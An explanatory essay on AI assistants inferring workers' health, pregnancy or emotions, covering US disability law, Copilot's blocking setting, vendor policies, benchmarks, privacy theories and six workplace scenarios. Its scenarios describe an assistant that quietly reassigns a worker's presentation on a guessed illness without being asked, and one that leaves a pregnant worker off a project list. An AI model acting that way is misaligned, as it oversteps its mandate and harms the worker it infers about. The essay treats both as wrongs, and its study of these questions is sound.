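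The closest precedent is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Three brothers worked for Rent-A-Center, which required employees seeking promotion to take a set of tests. These included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which psychologists use to help diagnose conditions such as depression and paranoia. The company did not promote employees whose results deviated too far from its preferred profile.

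Rent-A-Center argued that the test was not a medical examination, because no psychologist interpreted the answers and the company scored them only for traits relevant to the job. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, disagreed. It reasoned that the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and that using it was likely to keep people with mental illnesses out of better jobs, however the company scored it.

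By this reasoning, an employer that ran a depression-detecting voice tool on its staff would probably be conducting a medical examination, even if it called the result an "engagement score". The employer would then have to justify the examination as a business necessity, which would be hard with a tool as inaccurate as the one Mazur and colleagues tested.

A general-purpose assistant is a harder case, because nobody designed it to detect illness and the worker takes no test. The ADA restricts inquiries as well as examinations, so it could apply even if, as an employer might argue, reading messages the company already holds is not an examination. Under EEOC guidance, asking a coworker or a doctor about an employee's disability counts as an inquiry. It is hard to see why asking an assistant whether a worker seems depressed would be different. California's civil rights regulator says that, under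 rules in force since October 2025, automated assessments that elicit information about a disability may be unlawful medical inquiries.

The argument is much weaker when nobody has asked about an employee's health. If an assistant privately infers an illness while choosing project leaders, the employer has not made an inquiry in any ordinary sense. A resignation score that rises with absences is even further from the test in *Karraker*, because it is meant to predict departures and illness is only one possible reason for a high score. A court would have to rely on the effect alone, whereas the Seventh Circuit also relied on the test's design.

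These rules apply even less to pregnancy, because US law does not treat an ordinary pregnancy as a disability. Under EEOC guidance, employers may even ask a pregnant employee when her baby is due. The woman in the finance department would have little basis under the ADA for objecting to the inference itself, but she could still sue for pregnancy discrimination if the assistant left her off the list of project leaders because of it.

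## What an AI system should refuse to infer about a worker

The companies that sell AI systems can set stricter limits on guesses about workers than US law does, and some already do.

### Microsoft's setting for Copilot

During a Teams meeting, a participant can ask Microsoft's Copilot assistant whether a colleague seems happy, and Copilot will judge from what the colleague has said. A company can block such answers. Office 365 for IT Pros' December 2024 guide, *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings*, explains that the blocking setting is off by default and that only a senior IT administrator can turn it on, for one group of accounts. Copilot then declines to answer when anyone in that group asks about people's performance, emotions or personal traits.

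Copilot refuses questions from people in the group, but it still answers questions about them from people outside it. The guide shows Copilot refusing one participant and answering the same question from another who is outside the group. If a company restricted its engineers but not their managers, the managers could still ask which engineers seemed unhappy. The setting also controls only what Copilot states, not what it infers or how an inference might affect a meeting summary. As the European Commission interprets it, the EU ban on emotion recognition probably does not require a company to turn the setting on, because Copilot works from people's words.

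Microsoft's own German works council, an elected body that represents employees, had already raised similar complaints and at first resisted Copilot, according to Microsoft's account of the rollout (2024). The council feared that Copilot's answers could amount to evaluations of individual employees or unsupported inferences about them. For example, Copilot might rank employees by their performance in a meeting if someone asked. Carsten Schleicher, who chairs the council, said that generative AI "could be used to establish performance and behavior control in a company."

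The council eventually agreed to a "tolerance phase", in which staff could use Copilot under restrictions while the council reviewed it. The French council did the same and gave its approval in February 2024. The Dutch council was the last to agree. This account comes from the company and is favorable to it, but it shows that employees with a formal say can get engineers to look at a problem before a product spreads. Workers without a council depend on an administrator who knows that the setting exists.

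Microsoft also advises customers to avoid uses of Copilot that could affect someone's access to employment or its terms. It says that Copilot uses only data that the person asking can already open, but this limit does little to prevent inference, because a manager may be allowed to open all the records that together suggest a pregnancy.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid

Model developers also set rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bans inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans building or supporting emotion recognition in any setting, with the same two exceptions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention emotions.

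| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education | Banned in any setting | No specific rule |
| Inferring other sensitive traits | Banned as a way of evaluating or classifying people | Banned from biometric data, for traits such as race and religion | No specific rule |
| Monitoring people | Banned without authorization, for private or sensitive information | Banned without consent | Banned without consent |
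| Decisions about jobs | A human must review high-stakes actions | A qualified human must review them, and the worker must know that AI was involved | A human must supervise automated decisions that harm people's rights |

Neither emotion rule is limited to biometric data. A manager who used an OpenAI model to search six months of a worker's messages for signs of misery would break OpenAI's rules, even though the EU ban probably would not apply. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, a help page for customers, also includes inferring emotions at work in its list of prohibited practices, without mentioning biometric data.

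Anthropic's policy has a large exception for analysis or tracking "that individuals have agreed to", though workers may not feel free to refuse. Anthropic has been stricter about agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Its *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* prohibits using them to build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances, which seems to cover pregnancy.

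The rules on job decisions leave gaps as well. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described its employment safeguards as requirements for consumer-facing uses. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. It applies the safeguards to anyone who uses Anthropic's products for the decisions it lists, including promotions, shifts and performance evaluations. The policy doesn't list choosing a project leader, so the woman in the finance department might have no right under it to know that AI produced the list of names.

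These policies are contracts between a vendor and its customer, and a worker is usually not a party to them. If the vendor discovers a violation, its main remedy is to warn the customer or cut off access. OpenAI can also approve otherwise banned uses for particular partners.

### What developers tell their models to do

Developers also publish specifications that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that a model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Its examples are recorded facts, such as a mayor's personal phone number or employees' home addresses.

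However, the same document allows the model to translate, summarize, classify or analyze text that a user supplies, even when it contains private information. The model should assume that the user has permission to share the text. For example, it may turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, so rearranging it adds little risk.

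That reasoning does not hold for inference. A manager who pastes in a worker's calendar and messages has the records but may not know that they suggest a pregnancy. The rule does limit the model to material drawn from the user's input and bar it from adding new disallowed content, so the most natural reading is that the model may list the worker's appointments but should not guess the reason for them. A request to label each message as cheerful or unhappy is harder to place because it both classifies text and infers something about a person.

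Anthropic relies more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks the company's model, Claude, to help both the people it works with and society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. When a manager asks about a worker, Claude has to weigh the interests of that worker, who is not in the conversation.

### Whether models follow such rules

Published tests cover similar situations, but not these. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) generates the personnel records of a fictional company and checks whether a model shows them only to people with permission. Fazlija and colleagues used it to put 10,500 questions to models, some from ordinary users or supervisors and others from people trying to trick the model. A model gets the worst score if it reveals a record to someone without permission or refuses someone who has it.

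In that test, the right people are the employee, the personnel department and the employee's supervisor. This makes sense for a salary, but a supervisor, above all, should not receive a guess about a pregnancy. A model could therefore pass the test and still answer a manager's question about who might be pregnant.

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) comes closer to testing inference. It gives models fictional profiles and tasks in areas such as hiring and insurance, and checks whether their answers reveal personal details unnecessarily. It also records when a model guesses an attribute from a stereotype, such as a person's origin from their name.

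A direct test would give a model the same records and change only who is asking. It would also need records with no signs of pregnancy, because a refusal can itself reveal a likely pregnancy. Suppose a tester uses 50 sets of records that suggest a pregnancy and 50 that do not, and the model refuses to discuss 45 of the first group and 5 of the second. Although the model never mentions pregnancy, 90% of its refusals are for records that suggest one.

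### Four views of what is wrong with an inference

The vendors explain little in their rules about why an inference would be wrong. Four views in philosophy and law differ on the reason, and each can be tested on the case of the woman the assistant left off the list of project leaders.

Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She judges a flow of information by whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. The woman told her assistant to keep her mornings free so that it would manage her calendar. When the assistant uses that request to advise her manager, both the recipient and the terms change, which makes the flow improper even if the guess is right. But offices have few settled norms for an assistant that serves a worker and her manager at once. In such cases, Nissenbaum asks whether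 the new practice serves the purposes and values of the setting. An employer could reply that planning who will be available is one purpose of a workplace, so the theory still needs an argument about fairness to reject this use.

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, proposes that companies should have to justify inferences that are hard to verify and are either invasive or could damage someone's reputation. A company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and that the method is reliable. People could then challenge the result. The woman's pregnancy may be relevant to a project that starts in September, since she could be away. But her search about parental pay is not an acceptable basis for assigning work, so the inference would fail even if the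 system were right 99% of the time. The proposal works less well when a company does not know that it is making an inference, which could happen here because the assistant produced only a list of names.

Daniel Solove argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that the law should stop giving special protection to particular kinds of data and look at use, harm and risk instead. Ordinary data reveal so much, he argues, that nobody can draw a stable line around the sensitive kinds. On this view, it does not matter whether a calendar counts as health data or whether the model ever represented a pregnancy. It matters that the woman lost a project because of records connected with her pregnancy. The same inference would be harmless if it only led the assistant to remind her privately about a leave form. This approach fits the case well, but the harm is hard to detect, so a regulator that waits for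 complaints would hear from few people like her. Solove's focus on risk suggests a remedy, since the law could require employers to test an assistant before they use it.

The last view is that an inference can wrong someone even if nobody states it or acts on it. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a person with a drinking problem who has been sober for eight months. A guest at a reception spills wine on the person's sleeve, and the person's spouse later smells it and silently concludes that the person has started drinking again. The spouse has some evidence, but Basu and Schroeder think the belief itself wrongs the person.

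Pregnancy is not a failing, so the woman in the finance department might not feel insulted in the same way. She might still object that someone had worked it out before she chose to tell them. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson offer a reason in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), arguing that people can keep a right to privacy over facts that others infer from information they have made public. A company chooses whether to run software on its workers' records, so it cannot defend the inference by saying that people cannot help noticing things. That choice can wrong a worker even if a language model has no beliefs.

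The assistant's list is wrong under all four views. The views differ on a guess that stays private and changes nothing, which would be permissible under Solove's approach but might not be under the last view.

### Which inferences people accept

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes a small study of how people felt about such guesses. Researchers built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users in the United States and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Each participant picked one inference in each of six categories, such as goals and relationships, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining one in each category. One participant had only one inference about relationships, so participants rated 215 in total instead of 216.

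Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they reported more interest than distress. One said the tool was "almost like a journal." But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Surprise made a large difference:

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.7 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.2 |
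| Neither | 82 | 4.8 |

Some accurate inferences still bothered people. Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but saw little use in the system knowing 23 of those. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Another was disturbed by an accurate inference that touched on gender identity. Some inferences were wrong because the tool treated the content of a task as fact about the user. For example, one participant pasted in a job description, and the tool applied a detail from it to the participant.

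Participants' comfort also depended on who used the inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants felt they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others.

The researchers did not ask about employers. A manager would plausibly score low, since a worker's agreement with an assistant does not obviously extend to her manager, but nobody has measured this. The participants were also younger and more familiar with AI than most people, and they had volunteered to see what a system could infer about them, unlike a worker whose assistant makes such inferences without asking.

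The study recommends letting users accept or reject a new inference, correct a stored one or let it expire, and approve each outside recipient. For the woman in the finance department, these controls would help only if her employer could not see how she used them, because a log showing that she had rejected the inference "may be pregnant" would be as revealing as the inference itself.

### Six requests

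The table lists proposed limits that follow from giving weight to all four views. The views support some of these limits more strongly than others.

| Request | What the system may infer | Whom it may tell | What it may store | What it may act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker asks whether she is burning out | Signs of strain in records she chooses | Only her | Nothing, unless she asks | Whatever she decides |
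| A manager asks who may be pregnant | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
| The personnel department asks why a team is losing people | Causes that many people share | The department, in totals | Findings about groups | Pay, workload and management |
| A safety system checks a driver for fatigue | Drowsiness at that moment | The driver, then a safety contact if the driver continues | A brief record of the alert | A break |
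| An assistant reschedules work around a suspected illness | A pattern in the schedule, without a cause | The worker | A preference that she confirms | Changes that she approves |
| An auditor looks for bias against disabled staff | Differences between groups | The employer, in totals | Volunteered data, kept apart until the audit ends | Fixing the biased system |

### A worker asks about her own burnout

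The worker asks the question and benefits from the answer, so refusing her would be paternalistic. She already has the records and wants help understanding them. An assistant could point out that she has sent twice as many messages after 9 p.m. since September and has canceled most of her lunches. Because evidence from messages and sensors is weak, it should add that a busy month would look the same. Wachter and Mittelstadt's test of reliability matters most here, since the answer would not violate contextual integrity if it goes only to her.

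The vendors' rules are less clear. OpenAI's ban on inferring emotions at work, read literally, covers this request, but the medical exception may apply, and the ban appears among rules that protect other people's privacy. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any assessment of an individual's mental health before the individual receives it, but exempts general advice about stress. An employer that built a burnout checker on Claude would have to work out whether it was offering an assessment or general advice. If the employer can read the conversation, the assistant should tell the worker so before she describes her symptoms.

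A stronger objection to refusing is that an assistant that never makes inferences about mental health might miss someone in danger. OpenAI tells its models to respond supportively when the context strongly suggests a risk to a user's life, even if the user has not said so. That requires an inference about mental health.

But the reason for responding to the person in the conversation does not justify scanning all staff and reporting those flagged to their managers. Suppose five of a company's 10,000 staff are in acute danger, and software detects four of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would report about 104 people, 100 of them wrongly. A private message with a helpline number would do those 100 little harm, but a report to their managers could damage their careers. If someone appears to be in immediate danger, a trained responder should take over, not the person's manager.

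### A manager asks who may be pregnant

All four views support a refusal. An answer would help the manager plan, but the worker would lose control over the news and perhaps lose a project. The assistant should refuse the same way for every team.

Managers are more likely to ask who can run a project that starts in September. An assistant can answer that from the availability and leave that workers have entered, and should ignore the coffee remark and the search about parental pay. The drawback of letting workers decide when to announce a pregnancy is that the manager will sometimes get less warning of an absence than the data could have provided.

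A refusal will not stop a determined employer, who can switch to another tool, such as a model that anyone can download and run without a vendor's rules, and only a law can give the worker a remedy. But a refusal can stop a casual question. The office assistant already has the calendars, messages and searches in one place, and a manager who wanted to use another tool would have to export them first, which takes effort and leaves evidence of what the manager was trying to find out.

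### The personnel department asks why a team is losing people

An analysis of why workers leave can benefit them as much as the employer, because it may find that the cause is a bad manager or low pay. Solove's approach would favor an analysis that leads to better conditions. Under contextual integrity, the source of the data is also important, because people expect the department to read their exit surveys but not their complaints to a friend in a chat.

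Anthropic's policy permits aggregated analysis, which needs large groups, as Castlight's reports did. If three people have left a team of nine, the finding that "one left to care for a sick parent" identifies that person to everyone who knew the team. The system should combine several teams or report only causes that many people mention. If it is then asked who will leave next, it should refuse, because answering would turn a study of working conditions into a list of people suspected of planning to leave.

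### A safety system checks a driver for fatigue

The employer installs the system, and it benefits the driver and everyone else on the road. OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions for safety. The inference can be useful even when it is usually wrong, as long as the mistakes do little harm. If a system warns a driver ten times in a month and is right once, he takes nine unnecessary short breaks, and the tenth warning may save his life. If the same ten alerts went into his personnel file, nine of them would count against him unfairly.

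The views therefore disagree less about detecting drowsiness than about what happens to the record. Contextual integrity supports warning a drowsy driver in the cab but not using old alerts at his next appraisal. The reasonable-inferences test also requires the system to work for the individual driver, because one that measures eyelid closure could repeatedly misjudge someone whose eyelids naturally droop. None of the views gives the employer a reason to infer why the driver is tired, since he needs to stop driving whether the cause is a sleep disorder, a new baby or a second job.

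### An assistant quietly reschedules around a suspected illness

In this case, an assistant detects that a worker has canceled three early meetings and looked up a clinic, and it moves her presentation to a colleague without being asked. This may spare her a difficult morning, but if she was researching the clinic for her father, she may lose the chance to impress a client because of a wrong guess. She cannot correct the guess because she does not know about it.

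Under Solove's approach, the change might be acceptable if it helped her. On the view that an inference can itself wrong someone, the change would be objectionable whether or not it helped her. The user study offers some support for this second view. One participant thought a visible recommendation was less intrusive than a system that silently changed how it talked to the user, which was "when it gets creepy."

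The assistant can be just as useful if it asks. It could point out that she has moved several early meetings and offer to keep her mornings free for the rest of the month. If she agrees, it needs to store only the preference and an end date.

An assistant can explain to everyone how to request an adjustment, and offer captions or a later start to anyone who wants them. This would help address the criticism that refusing to infer disability blocks adjustments for disabled workers, who may not know what they can ask for. Secretly guessing that a worker is disabled would be a poor substitute, because the guess may not entitle her to any adjustment.

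### An auditor looks for bias against disabled staff

A ban on all inferences about disability could hide a system's bias, since an auditor who does not know which workers are disabled cannot compare their treatment with that of other workers. Solove's approach clearly favors the audit, but the auditor does not have to infer who is disabled, and doing so makes the comparison less accurate.

Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 staff are disabled, and that an assistant recommends 20% of them for good projects and 40% of everyone else. The auditor uses software that identifies 70% of the disabled workers and wrongly labels 10% of the others. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the recommendations, the results would be:

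| Group | Staff | Recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Not disabled | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| Labeled disabled | 160 | 50 | 31% |
| Labeled not disabled | 840 | 330 | 39% |

The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the audit finds a gap of only 8. It also creates a list of 160 people labeled as disabled, more than half of them incorrectly.

An outside auditor could instead invite staff to disclose disabilities in confidence and give the employer only totals. Some disabled workers would not answer, so the auditor could also test the assistant on invented workers whose records differ only in signs of a disability, such as regular medical appointments. That test requires no real person's health data. OpenAI's policy has no general exception for bias audits, so an auditor who still needed to infer real workers' disabilities would have to ask OpenAI for approval.
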